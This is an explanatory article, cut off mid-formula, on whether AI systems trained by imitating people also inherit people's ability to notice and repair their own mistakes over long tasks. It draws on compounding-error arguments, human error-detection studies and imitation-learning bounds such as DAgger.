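# Whether AI systems that imitate humans inherit human error recovery over long tasks

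## What would it mean for an imitator to inherit human error recovery?

Imitation learning trains an AI system on examples of human behaviour, such as written text, the movements of a robot arm under a person's control, or an office worker's keystrokes. The system learns to produce what the person would have produced next. Many robots learn to handle objects this way. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also begin this way, by learning to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in mostly human-written text. Most current language models then go through other kinds of training, so few of the systems in daily use are pure imitators.

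People make mistakes on long tasks but still finish them, because they notice and correct many of those mistakes. A system that imitates people will make mistakes too, including some that no person would make. It is much less clear whether it will also copy people's ability to notice and correct them. Some AI safety researchers propose human imitation as a design for advanced AI, reasoning that a system that acts as a decent person would act is about as safe as that person. This argument only works if the system resembles the person for the whole task, and an imitator that cannot recover from its own mistakes may resemble the person less with every step.

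### A bookkeeping job

Suppose a company wants software to close its annual accounts. A bookkeeper, the demonstrator, works through a year of invoices, receipts and bank statements while a program records every screen she sees and every entry she makes. Engineers then train an imitator on the recordings. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. The system predicts the next action in each recorded situation, and training adjusts it until its predictions match what the bookkeeper did.

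During training, the imitator always starts from a situation the bookkeeper created, but at work it starts from situations it created itself. Language models have the same gap between training and use. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish between training, where the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens (known as teacher forcing), and use, where it predicts from its own preceding tokens, right or wrong.

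The per-step error is the probability that the imitator's next action is a mistake. The horizon is the length of the task, measured imperfectly in steps or in the time a skilled person would need. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run takes, since repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. Recovery adds steps, and the imitator can make another mistake at each one.

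Suppose the bookkeeper types £450 for an invoice of £540. Wang and colleagues borrow terms from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems that must keep working when parts of them go wrong. In these terms, the slip of the finger is a fault, the wrong figure in the ledger is an error, and false accounts reaching the tax office are a failure. Error recovery is whatever happens after the error to keep it from becoming a failure.

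Error recovery has two parts, detection and repair. A bookkeeper detects an error when she compares the ledger with the bank statement at the end of the month and finds them £90 apart. She repairs it by finding the wrong entry, correcting it, and redoing any total that depended on it. An experienced bookkeeper would look for two swapped digits, because a difference divisible by nine often comes from such a swap. A careless one may detect the error without repairing it, by adding a £90 line called "sundry expenses" that makes the books balance but leaves them wrong. Wang and colleagues found that AI agents (language models that act through software tools over many steps) also detected errors without repairing them. In the failed runs they studied, a warning often led to no effective correction.

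### Four conditions for inheritance

For the imitator to take over the bookkeeper's ability to recover, four things have to be true.

1. People recover. The bookkeeper has to catch and mend a good share of her own mistakes. If she lets most of them through, a faithful copy of her will do so as well.

2. The recordings show it. A screen recording that keeps the wrong entry, the search through the March invoices and the correction is a lesson in recovery. The finished ledger alone may hold no trace of the search. Much of the text that language models learn from is closer to the finished ledger, because published writing seldom includes the author's wrong turns.

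3. Training picks it up. Corrections are a small part of most recordings, and plain behaviour cloning gives them no more weight than any routine entry. A system could match the bookkeeper on 99% of her actions and have learned almost nothing about how to hunt down a discrepancy.

4. It carries over to mistakes that only the imitator makes. The bookkeeper swaps digits, so the recordings contain swapped digits and their repair. She does not invent a supplier, post six invoices to it and then treat those invoices as proof that the supplier exists. An imitator might. It would then be in an undemonstrated state, meaning a situation that it reached by its own actions and that no demonstration contains.

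An imitator could correct every typically human slip as well as the bookkeeper does and still be unable to recover from a mistake that people don't typically make. Such a mistake can lead to states that no human demonstrated, and the mathematical bounds for behaviour cloning also depend on what happens in those states. The fact that the system copies people who are good at fixing mistakes is therefore not enough to settle whether it inherits their error recovery.

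### The argument from compounding error

The pessimistic case starts from a short piece of arithmetic. Write e for the per-step error and n for the number of steps, and suppose that the task succeeds only if every step is right. If each step goes wrong with the same probability, whatever came before it, the chance of success is

(1 − e)^n

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200. It falls below one half at 69 steps. For a small error rate e, the halfway point is at about 0.69/e steps (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), so cutting the error rate tenfold allows a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. At any error rate above zero, that chance shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. At 99% accuracy, the chance of completing a 1,000-entry ledger without a mistake is about 4 in 100,000. A bookkeeper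 who got one entry in a hundred wrong would have the same chance of a spotless first pass, but her accounts come out right because she reconciles them.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this the best-known objection to language models. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, has it in his own words. Each time a model produces a token, there is some probability that the token leaves the set of reasonable answers. If those errors are independent, the probability of staying inside the set falls exponentially with the length of the answer. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". He drew large conclusions from the argument all the same. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* describes 67 slides in which he pointed to this mathematics as a fundamental limit and concluded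 that language models "are not controllable". ("Auto-regressive" refers to the practice of generating text one token at a time and feeding each token back in as input.)

Bachmann and Nagarajan state the argument precisely. They take a prompt with only one correct response, of length L, and suppose that if the response is correct so far, the model gets the next token wrong with probability about ε. The probability that the whole output is correct is then about (1 − ε)^L. If ε is 0.01, the probability of at least one wrong token within 200 tokens is about 0.86.

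This version of LeCun's argument depends less on independence than his wording suggests. If ε is the chance of a mistake given that everything so far is right, the product follows from the ordinary rules of conditional probability, provided ε stays about the same from step to step. The stronger assumption is finality, the idea that a single wrong step settles the outcome. The argument assumes this by defining success as an exact match with one correct sequence. A bookkeeper who enters £450, notices the mistake and corrects it to £540 has not matched that sequence, but her accounts are right.

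### Is an error final?

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but disputes its fit to real systems. The formula, (1 − e)^n, requires a constant error rate, independent errors, and no way to repair an error later. To test whether real systems meet these requirements, Miranda proposes plotting success against length for systems that work with a hard checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and seeing whether a model that includes recovery fits the curve better than the formula does. The post reports no results, so it offers a rival hypothesis without evidence. Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly reply that a model that is nearly always right about the next token may need only an outer program that checks for errors, steps back and tries another continuation.

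In both replies, recovery depends partly on an external checker that somebody else built. That may be good engineering, but it doesn't show whether the imitator can recover at all on its own.

Current theory still commonly assumes that errors are final. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and a reference text, and assumes that adding more text never reduces it, so that an error in one token "is not undone by later tokens". *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) goes further and presents as fact that such models cannot roll back an early error by themselves.

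A language model that generates text in the usual way cannot delete a token once it has produced it, but it can still correct an error. In traditional bookkeeping, an accountant likewise leaves a wrong entry in the ledger and posts a second entry that reverses it, so the balance comes out right. A model does the same when it writes "that is wrong, the total should be 540", provided that it goes on to use the new figure. However, the mistake stays in the model's context, where it may influence later steps.

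*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often latent reasoning models reverse themselves. These models work on a problem in internal numerical states, without writing words, before they answer. The study tracked which option a model favoured at each internal step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three consecutive steps, then moved to a different one for at least three steps and finished there. Accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the others. The abandoned answer was usually superficially tempting. In 72% of reversals, it was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance.

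This refutes any general claim that a wrong intermediate answer must stay wrong, but it is weaker evidence of reliable repair. Only 52% of the reversals ended on the correct answer. The accuracy comparison is between different questions, so it does not show that reversing caused the improvement. Changing an answer that nobody has yet acted on is also easier than correcting a ledger in which forty later entries depend on a wrong one.

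### Is the error rate constant?

The other line of reply concerns e itself. Wang and colleagues write the general case as a product in which every step has its own hazard rate, the chance of failing at that step given no failure so far:

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

The familiar formula is the special case in which every λ equals e. Wang and colleagues call it only a baseline, because the real hazard may depend on the task, what has already happened in the run, and the checks in place.

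Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that mistakes concentrate on a small number of tokens. Most words in a text follow almost automatically from grammar and from what stands before them. A minority, such as factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic, depend on distant context, and one measurement they cite puts that minority at about 9% of tokens. With k such key tokens in a text of n tokens, their formula is

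P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much smaller rate on the rest, which they expect to approach zero as context builds up. If k grows only with the logarithm of n, success declines as a power of n, far more gently than an exponential. If k stops growing at some point, because even a long argument contains a limited number of real decisions, success stops declining too.

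This argument depends on the hypothesis that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the text, n. The 9% figure does not support that hypothesis. If key tokens are a fixed share of the text, k is proportional to n and the decline is still exponential, though at a lower rate. Arbuzov and colleagues call their framework a synthesis rather than a derivation, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured its quantities together on one benchmark. In their account, a model that gets a key token wrong continues fluently along the wrong line. Such errors are rarer than the simple formula implies, but they are also harder to recover from.

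Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small task with only one difficult decision. Several paths lead from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. In training the model sees the correct path so far, so at most points it can find the next node by looking up the single link that leads on from the last one. This trick fails only at the first step from the centre, where the model must choose between the paths, and it removes the pressure to learn how to choose. Two widely used network designs, the Transformer and Mamba, failed the task, although tracing the path backwards from the goal solves it. Such a model makes one large error at the first step and few afterwards, so its low average per-step error is a poor guide to its chance of success. Bachmann and Nagarajan also point out that an outer checker cannot rescue a plan that the model never learned, so their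 earlier reply holds only where training has worked.

The chance of an error at each step can also rise during a run. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model where every earlier error slightly raises the chance of the next. If q is the error rate with no earlier errors and c is the strength of the effect, the rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). With illustrative values of 1% for q and 0.02 for c, the error rate at step 70 would be close to 4%. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data. The formula is still useful because critics of (1 − e)^n sometimes write as if dropping its assumptions could only improve the outlook, and it shows how doing so could worsen it.

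LeCun's second argument still stands, because it is about coverage and does not need the exponential formula. Fridman asked him whether a model might be pulled back towards the truth, since the truth is presumably well represented in the training data. LeCun said no. Further training on good answers can cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, he said, but the space of possible prompts is so large that any training set covers only a tiny part of it, and the system will produce nonsense outside that part. Applied to a long task, this implies that an imitator's own mistakes carry it into situations that the training data do not contain. The fourth condition concerns whether its competence extends to those situations, which algebra cannot settle in advance.

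### A model with recovery in it

Wang and colleagues describe a simple model that allows for recovery and shows how much depends on it. At any step a run is in one of three states. It may be on course. It may be in error, meaning that something is wrong but the task can still succeed. Or it may be lost, meaning that the damage is irreversible. Three probabilities govern the movement between them:

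- q, the chance per step that a run on course falls into error;
- r, the chance per step that a run in error gets back on course;
- b, the chance per step that a run in error is lost.

In the bookkeeping job, q is the chance of a wrong entry, r is the chance of finding and correcting it during the next step, and b is the chance that the accounts are sent out, or an irrecoverable payment goes through, while the error is still there. If either happens, the run is lost and cannot recover.

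Wang and colleagues set q at 3% and b at 5% as illustrative values, not measurements. With r = 0, the chance of being on course after 100 steps is 0.97^100, or about 0.05. A further 0.06 of runs are in error but not yet lost, so about 0.11 survive. With r = 0.25, a run in error has a one-in-four chance of recovering at each step, and survival at 100 steps rises to about 0.64, although the system makes mistakes at the same rate. The table gives these values and two others for the same q and b.

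| Recovery chance per step (r) | Share of errors repaired before they become fatal | Not lost after 100 steps | On course at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 67% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 83% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 91% | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Once a run is in error, it is repaired before it is lost with probability r/(r + b). Even a modest r raises survival more than a large gain in accuracy does. With no recovery, halving the error rate q to 1.5% raises survival at 100 steps only from 0.11 to 0.31, while an r of 0.10 with the original q raises it to 0.44.

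Even with recovery, survival still declines exponentially. With r at 0.25, it drops below one half after about 150 steps instead of 44, and to about 1% by 1,000 steps. For a system to work reliably at any length, fatal errors must be extremely rare, which requires a very low q, a very low b, or repair that nearly always happens before an error becomes fatal. The value of b depends partly on the task, since a mistake in a draft ledger can be corrected for weeks, while one in a bank transfer may be correctable for only minutes.

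The single number r also does not distinguish detection from repair. If a system has to notice and fix an error within the same step, r is the chance that it notices the error multiplied by the chance that it then fixes it. A system that notices half of its errors and fixes half of those has an r of 0.25. A system that notices every error but fixes none has an r of zero, the same as one that notices none.

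A more serious problem is that r can differ between kinds of mistake, so an average can mislead. Suppose that half of an imitator's errors are typical human ones, which it repairs with probability 0.5 per step, as its demonstrator would, and that the other half are peculiar to the imitator, which never repairs them. The average r is still 0.25, but survival at 100 steps is 0.28 rather than the 0.64 that a uniform r of 0.25 would give, because the unrepaired errors keep accumulating however well the system handles the rest. A test that presents an imitator with typical human errors and counts its corrections would miss the errors it never repairs. A better test would measure r for the mistakes the imitator itself makes, including those no demonstrator ever made.

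## How well do people catch their own mistakes, and do records of their work show it?

The first condition for inheritance is that people catch a good share of their own mistakes, and research on human error only partly supports it. In laboratory tasks with quick feedback, people notice most of their errors in carrying out a plan. They often notice fewer errors in the plan itself, and they can miss nearly all errors that have no visible result. Much of the reliability of skilled work comes from other people checking it. Most records of finished work leave out the corrections.

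### Slips, lapses and planning mistakes

*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) follows the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason in dividing errors into three kinds. In a slip, a person means to do the right thing but does something else, as when a bookkeeper types £450 instead of £540. In a lapse, she forgets a step, such as posting an invoice. In a mistake, she does what she meant to do, but the plan was wrong. For example, she might charge a three-year insurance premium to a single year because she believes the rules require it. "Planning mistake" is a clearer name for this last kind, since "mistake" also has its everyday meaning.

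People detect errors largely by comparing what happened with what they intended. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, in *Prospective issues for error detection*, treat intention as central to both classifying and detecting errors. After a slip, the wrong figure looks wrong to the bookkeeper because it differs from what she meant to enter, but after a planning mistake the entry matches her intention, so the comparison reveals no error. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason warned that such mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods" and that people may dispute them even after someone points them out.

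### How people notice an error

People correct some mistakes almost at once. Rabbitt (1966) timed people as they responded to a stream of signals, choosing from four or ten possible responses. Responses that corrected an error came 100 to 150 milliseconds sooner than equivalent correct responses. Apparently people did not have to work out the answer again. Foerster et al. (2022) measured the force of key presses over time and found signs that people were actively cancelling wrong presses within the first 100 milliseconds, before the press reached full force.

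For the diary study *Detection of Everyday Errors*, the psychologist Abigail Sellen asked 75 people to report their errors during the day and how they had discovered them. She analyzed nearly 600 slips and mistakes. According to Alexander, people discovered about 40% of the errors from the outcome and 11% from the action itself. In another 8% of cases, something blocked the action, as when the wrong key will not turn in a lock. Another person had to step in for about 16%. The remaining 26% were lapses, which people remembered because of a reminder or a goal they had left unfinished. A diary contains only the errors that somebody noticed, so these figures show how people detected errors, not what share of all their errors they detected.

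To notice a mistake from its outcome, a person must have some expectation of the result, be able to see the actual result, and pay enough attention to compare the two. Sometimes a vague expectation is enough. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, found that people working on statistics problems most often caught an error because a calculation gave an extreme value. People can't catch an error this way if it produces a plausible number.

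### What share do they catch?

The most direct measurements come from experiments in which people think aloud while they work, so the researcher can hear when they realise something is wrong. In Carl Martin Allwood's 1984 study, which Alexander describes, sixteen people solved two statistical problems and detected 69% of their errors. They caught 87% of execution errors, which correspond to slips, but only 52% of errors in choosing a solution method, which correspond to planning mistakes.

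People also found the two kinds of error in different ways. They caught 64% of all execution errors through sudden realisation, but only 23% of method errors. They caught another 26% of method errors because a result looked odd. According to Alexander, checks made without any suspicion of an error caught just 2% of execution errors and 5% of method errors. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) says that such checks found many of the errors caught in the same experiment, so the two accounts disagree about how much routine checking achieved.

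These rates vary from task to task. In the 1982 study by Allwood and Montgomery, twenty people detected only 25 of 56 errors, although half had instructions to check each step. Alexander also reports a 1987 experiment by Antonio Rizzo and colleagues in which sixteen people searched a computer database. They made 1,277 errors and caught 1,097, or 86%. In one version of the task, people missed slips and planning mistakes at nearly the same rate, between 14% and 18%. In the other, they missed only 5% of slips and lapses but 32% of the mistakes that came from faulty reasoning about an unfamiliar problem.

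Planning mistakes are therefore not always harder to catch. A plausible explanation is that a database gives quick feedback on a bad plan by returning the wrong item or nothing. The bookkeeper gets no such feedback on the insurance entry, because the ledger balances and the entry matches the bank statement.

Skilled people doing familiar work can miss all their own errors when they get no feedback. In 1962, as Alexander recounts, Kenneth Barker had an observer watch nine hospital nurses give medicines. The observer recorded 93 errors, and the nurses noticed none of them. More than a third were doses never given. A missed dose leaves nothing to see, and staff attributed the resulting symptoms to the illness. Barker estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 medication errors a year, but staff had formally reported only 36. The sample was small, and the count presumably excluded mistakes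 that nurses corrected in time, such as picking up the wrong bottle and putting it back.

Deliberate review falls between these extremes. People proofreading text catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones, according to Panko's summary of earlier research. People inspecting a spreadsheet find about 60% of its errors on average, across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. One person inspecting computer code finds only 20% to 40%. Some errors are much harder to find than others in the same document. In one experiment with a spreadsheet containing fourteen errors, fewer than one in ten experienced developers found the three hardest.

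In many inspection experiments, people look for errors they didn't make. For example, in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), sixty students working alone found 63% of the eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. People reviewing their own work know better what they meant, but they may still have the misunderstanding that caused the error. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about self-correction, but they do show that a careful review misses many errors, even when the reviewer knows there are errors to find.

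Choosing a more experienced demonstrator may not help much. Panko reports that error rates fall little after about the first six months of practice, and that in one study experienced spreadsheet users inspected a sheet faster than novices but caught no more errors.

### How much reliability comes from other people?

People build both spreadsheets and commercial software from many small steps but check them very differently. In fourteen laboratory studies that Panko collected, 967 people working alone got an average of 3.9% of spreadsheet cells wrong. That rate presumably excludes mistakes they noticed and fixed along the way. If a final figure depends on 100 such cells, its chance of being right is (1 − 0.039)^100, or about 2%. Real spreadsheets look little better, since intensive inspections of 85 in actual use found errors in 94% of them.

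Programmers make errors at a similar rate, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines in four large collections of industrial data. Yet software companies remove roughly 90% of a program's errors before delivery, according to Panko, while spreadsheets mostly go into use without serious inspection. He attributes the difference to testing, which took 27% to 34% of all development resources in one survey of 84 software projects. Programmers inspect code in teams, and even a team typically finds only 60% to 80% of the errors, leaving the rest for later tests.

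Having more people check for errors helps less than one might expect. When Panko's students met in groups of three to check the spreadsheet again, the share of errors they caught rose from 63% to 83%. If each student had missed errors independently, three together would have caught about 95%. Some errors are hard for everyone to find, so each additional reviewer with similar skills helps less.

It helps more if the second person has separate information about what should happen. Alexander analysed 245 reports that airline crews filed with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme for incidents that did not become accidents. In the 224 cases where she could tell who noticed the error, air traffic control caught 53%, the pilot who made the error caught 24%, and the other crew member caught 19%. A pilot who mishears an altitude flies to the one they think they were given, so they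 have no reason to suspect a mistake. The controller knows the assigned altitude and can see that the aircraft is at a different one.

These percentages cover only errors that were not corrected immediately, so they are not detection rates for pilots in general. A pilot who notices a wrong setting and corrects it straight away has nothing to report, which probably explains why slips made up only a fifth of the incidents. When the reported errors were caught, other people caught them about three quarters of the time. Procedures also helped pilots catch some of their own errors. Routine checks, which the job requires, uncovered half of the omissions that someone on the flight deck noticed.

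The bookkeeper has similar support. A supplier complains that a payment is £90 short, the bank sends a statement that she did not write, and an auditor questions the insurance entry. Her accounts are correct partly because of these people. An imitator that takes over her job can benefit from them too, as long as the company keeps them in place, but this does not give it their ability to detect errors. Recordings of her work would show her correcting an error after an email warned her about it, but not how the sender detected it.

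### What the record keeps

Finished text shows the errors a typist missed but not the ones they corrected. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, had 168,960 volunteers copy fifteen sentences each and logged every keypress and its timing. Backspace and Delete accounted for 6.3% of keypresses, or about 2.3 per sentence. The submitted sentences had an average error rate of 1.17%. The log does not give an exact detection rate, because typists often delete correct letters to get back to a wrong one.

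Most finished work likewise contains only the errors that nobody caught. This is worse for an imitator than a record without any errors, because the uncaught errors appear to be correct work. Other records keep more of the process, as the table shows.

| Record | What it keeps of a correction | What it usually loses |
|---|---|---|
| Published text, final accounts | Little or nothing, apart from formal corrections | The error, the search and the repair |
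| Saved versions of a document or program | The difference between one version and the next | Anything fixed between two saves, and often the reason for a change |
| Keystroke log | Each deletion and retyping, with its timing | What the person was looking at and what she meant |
| Verbatim transcript of speech | Spoken repairs, such as "turn left, no, right" | Errors that the speaker stopped before saying them |
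| Screen recording | Comparing, searching and correcting on the screen | Checks in the head or on paper |
| Recording of someone thinking aloud | Doubts and reasons that the person puts into words | Checks too quick or automatic to describe |

The writer's intention is the hardest part to recover. The typing study's data include the sentence each person was trying to copy, so a reader of the log can tell which letters were wrong, but ordinary writing has no such reference. If someone deletes "Tuesday" and types "Thursday", a reader can't tell from the log whether they mistyped, looked at a calendar or changed their mind. Checking may also leave almost no trace. Panko cites research in which writers spent about a third of their time pausing to plan or check their work, and in a keystroke log such a pause is only a gap between two timestamps. Recordings of people thinking aloud capture far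 more of this, but they are scarce. Allwood's experiment had sixteen participants, compared with nearly 169,000 in the typing study.

An imitator may still learn to catch errors when the record doesn't show what the person intended. With enough examples, it could learn that a bookkeeper tends to look for an error when a ledger total is ten times larger than last month's, even if it never sees what total she expected. It might also infer what she was trying to do from the surrounding entries. It is most likely to learn to catch errors that show up on the screen and that the demonstrator then tracks down there, such as the £90 gap between the ledger and the bank statement.

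Records are much less likely to show people catching planning mistakes. If the bookkeeper never discovers that her insurance entry is wrong, the recording shows her making it confidently, nothing marks it as an error, and the imitator will copy it. If the auditor discovers it months later, the evidence is split between two people's work, and the reasoning that exposed the error may exist only in the auditor's notes.

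## Can demonstrations teach recovery from states no demonstrator reached?

Suppose two drivers drive identically within their lane, and each records a hundred hours on the motorway without leaving it. If their wheels ran onto the grass verge, the first would ease off the accelerator and steer back gradually, while the second would brake hard and steer back sharply. Their recordings are the same, so training on either set produces the same imitator. On the verge, that imitator may act like the first driver, the second, or neither.

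This is an identification problem, meaning that several hypotheses fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind won't separate them. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) states the problem exactly for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state. Every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that matches her in all the recorded states makes the recordings equally likely, because their probability does not depend on what she would have done in other states.

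The imitator's behaviour on the verge therefore depends on how it generalises from the recordings, which is shaped by the design of the network, the training procedure and any other data it has learned from. For example, it may have learned to steer harder the further it is from the centre of the lane. On the verge, this rule might bring the car back or spin it on wet grass, and recordings made inside the lane give no evidence about which would happen.

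### How many recoveries do recordings contain?

Drivers sometimes drift onto the verge and bookkeepers sometimes mistype figures, so recordings of their work contain a few recoveries. If a person slips once in 1,000 steps, 10,000 recorded steps contain about ten slips and at most about ten recoveries. If she notices 69% of her slips, the overall detection rate in Allwood's experiment, that maximum falls to about seven. Ten slips also cover few of the ways a person can go wrong. A kind of slip that accounts for one in twenty slips has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of not appearing among the ten.

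More data can provide more examples of human slips. A company can record a hundred bookkeepers instead of one, and language models learn from far more text than that. But every recovery in the data still starts from something a person did. Bookkeepers don't invent suppliers, so even a million hours of recordings contain no example of anyone removing an invented one from the accounts. The imitator may have seen bookkeepers delete duplicate invoices from real suppliers, and it may extend that skill to the invented one. Whether it does depends again on the learner's assumptions.

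### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this gap can hurt performance. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let e be the imitator's average error per step in the states the demonstrator visits, which can be measured on held-out recordings. The argument has four parts.

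1. As long as the imitator has agreed with the demonstrator at every step so far, it is in a state that she would also have reached, so its measured error rate applies.

2. The chance that it departs from her for the first time at step t is therefore at most e_t, its error rate at that step.

3. After a departure, the measured error rate says nothing about what happens next. The worst case is a cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which adds up to T − t + 1.

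4. Multiplying the chance of each first departure by its worst cost and adding up gives at most T(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T). The error rates sum to Te, so the total is at most eT².

As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the result, where J is the expected total cost of a run,

J(imitator) ≤ J(demonstrator) + eT²

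For a task of T = 100 steps with e = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10, out of a possible 100. Doubling T quadruples this bound. Once T reaches 1/e, here 1,000 steps, the bound equals the highest possible cost and no longer guarantees anything.

Like LeCun's argument, the third step assumes that errors are final, but here that is a worst case and may not happen. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the same sum gives about 5 instead of 10. The blog post *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially* describes a three-state example that reaches the full 10. The only difficult choice comes at the first step, and a wrong choice leads into a trap where every later step has a cost of 1. An imitator that gets this choice wrong 10% of the time and makes no other errors on the demonstrator's path has an average error of 0.001 over 100 steps. Its expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100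 = 10.

Errors can also grow quadratically in sequence prediction, the kind of task language models train on. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen, in which a model learns to predict each item from the correct previous item and then has to predict from its own output. With an error rate of 0.001, his formula gives an expected 4.7 wrong items in a sequence of 100, compared with 0.1 if the model always received the correct previous item.

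Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests that T can be read as an effective horizon, how long a single mistake can keep causing trouble, rather than the full length of the job. If a bookkeeper's bank reconciliation exposes every wrong entry at the end of the month, T is closer to a month's entries than to a year's. An imitator gets that shorter horizon only if something also stops its errors at the end of the month.

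### Asking the demonstrator

One way to fill the gap is to ask the demonstrator what she would do in the states the imitator reaches. Ross and colleagues built this into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Engineers first train an imitator on ordinary demonstrations. They then let it work, and the demonstrator labels each state it reaches with the action she would have taken there. The engineers add these labeled states to the earlier data, train a new imitator on all of it, and repeat. If the imitator invents a supplier in round three, the bookkeeper might label the resulting state "delete this supplier", which adds a recovery that no ordinary recording would contain.

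Bagnell describes DAgger's results in a kart-racing video game. An imitator trained by ordinary supervised learning failed three or four times a lap, while one trained with DAgger on the same number of labelled examples soon almost never fell off the track. No amount of extra data brought the supervised imitator's failure rate down to DAgger's. Its model was adequate for the task, and its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, so neither a weak model nor overfitting explains the failures.

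DAgger's guarantee depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts from then on. A small u means the demonstrator can recover easily from a mistake. If the imitator's error rate is e in the states it reaches itself, then over a task of T steps its cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uTe. DAgger finds an imitator that meets this bound, up to an additive constant, after a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT. The proof covers only certain kinds of learner, such as linear predictors, but Bagnell reports that the method also works well in practice with others.

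The table compares the two bounds for e = 0.001, leaving out DAgger's additive constant.

| Steps (T) | Plain cloning (eT²) | DAgger, u = 1 | DAgger, u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.5 | 5 |

At 100 steps, the bound is 10 for plain cloning and 0.1u for DAgger, so DAgger's advantage disappears when u reaches 100, meaning that one wrong action can ruin the whole task even if the demonstrator takes over afterward. The table also favors DAgger by using e = 0.001 for both methods. For plain cloning, e is the error rate in the demonstrator's states, but for DAgger it is the error rate in the imitator's own states, which are more varied and often stranger. Reaching 0.001 there may take a better model and much more of the demonstrator's time, and if the model can't reach it, DAgger's bound rises above 0.1u.

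Ross and colleagues' proof accounts for recovery by comparing a series of imaginary runs. In the first, the demonstrator does everything. In the next, the imitator takes the first step and she does the rest, and so on until the imitator does everything. In each run, the imitator takes one more step than in the last before the demonstrator takes over, so a mistake at that step makes the run at most u worse than the previous one. Adding up the T differences gives a bound of uTe.

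Recoverability therefore describes what the demonstrator could do after the error. A bookkeeper could remove the invented supplier in ten minutes, so u is small. But when the imitator does the accounts, it has to make the repair itself. DAgger trains it to do so, because the demonstrator labels the states where repairs are needed. Plain cloning provides no such labels. A clone could match the bookkeeper on 99.9% of screens from her own work and on almost none of the screens that follow its own strange errors. It would then fail at the task, even though she could easily have fixed those errors.

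### When asking does not help

Rajaraman and colleagues studied how well any learner could do given N demonstrations of a task with S distinct states and T steps. Behaviour cloning's expected shortfall is at most about ST²/N, and in the worst case no other method improves on this by more than a constant factor. A task twice as long then needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the same total shortfall.

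In the worst case, some states are so rare that N demonstrations will probably miss a few of them. A learner that meets one of these states has to guess, and a wrong guess sends it to a dead end where it gets no reward for the rest of the run. This limit also applies to learners that can question the demonstrator as they go, as DAgger does, because the demonstrator's answers can't help when no action leads out of the dead end. The result agrees with DAgger's bound, since recoverability there is as bad as it can be.

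These results concern the hardest environments, and Rajaraman and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about practice from them. They also found that behaviour cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example perfectly after one demonstration. That example proved that an imitator with a given error rate can do very badly, but not that training would produce such an imitator.

In this setting, knowing how the environment works helps more than questioning the demonstrator. If the learner knows where every action leads, the shortfall drops to about ST^1.5/N, and no method can bring it below about ST/N. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm splits the demonstrations in two. In states where the first half shows what the demonstrator did, it copies her. Elsewhere it uses its knowledge of the environment to choose actions that reach later states about as often as she does in the second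 half. The learner can then recover from a mistake without having seen that recovery demonstrated, because it knows where the demonstrator usually ends up and can work out how to get back there.

The same might be true of a bookkeeping imitator that has learned how accounting software responds to each command and what finished accounts look like. But the imitator would have to do more than predict the bookkeeper's next action. Rajaraman and colleagues show that choosing the policy that makes the recordings most likely is not enough, even when the environment is known, because every policy that matches the recordings achieves the same maximum likelihood.

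### Avoiding departures instead of repairing them

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a much more favourable result for plain cloning. They studied training with log-loss, which penalises the imitator by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's actual action. Language models use the same loss when they learn to predict the next token. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, the imitator's expected shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

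8R · ln(2M/δ) / N

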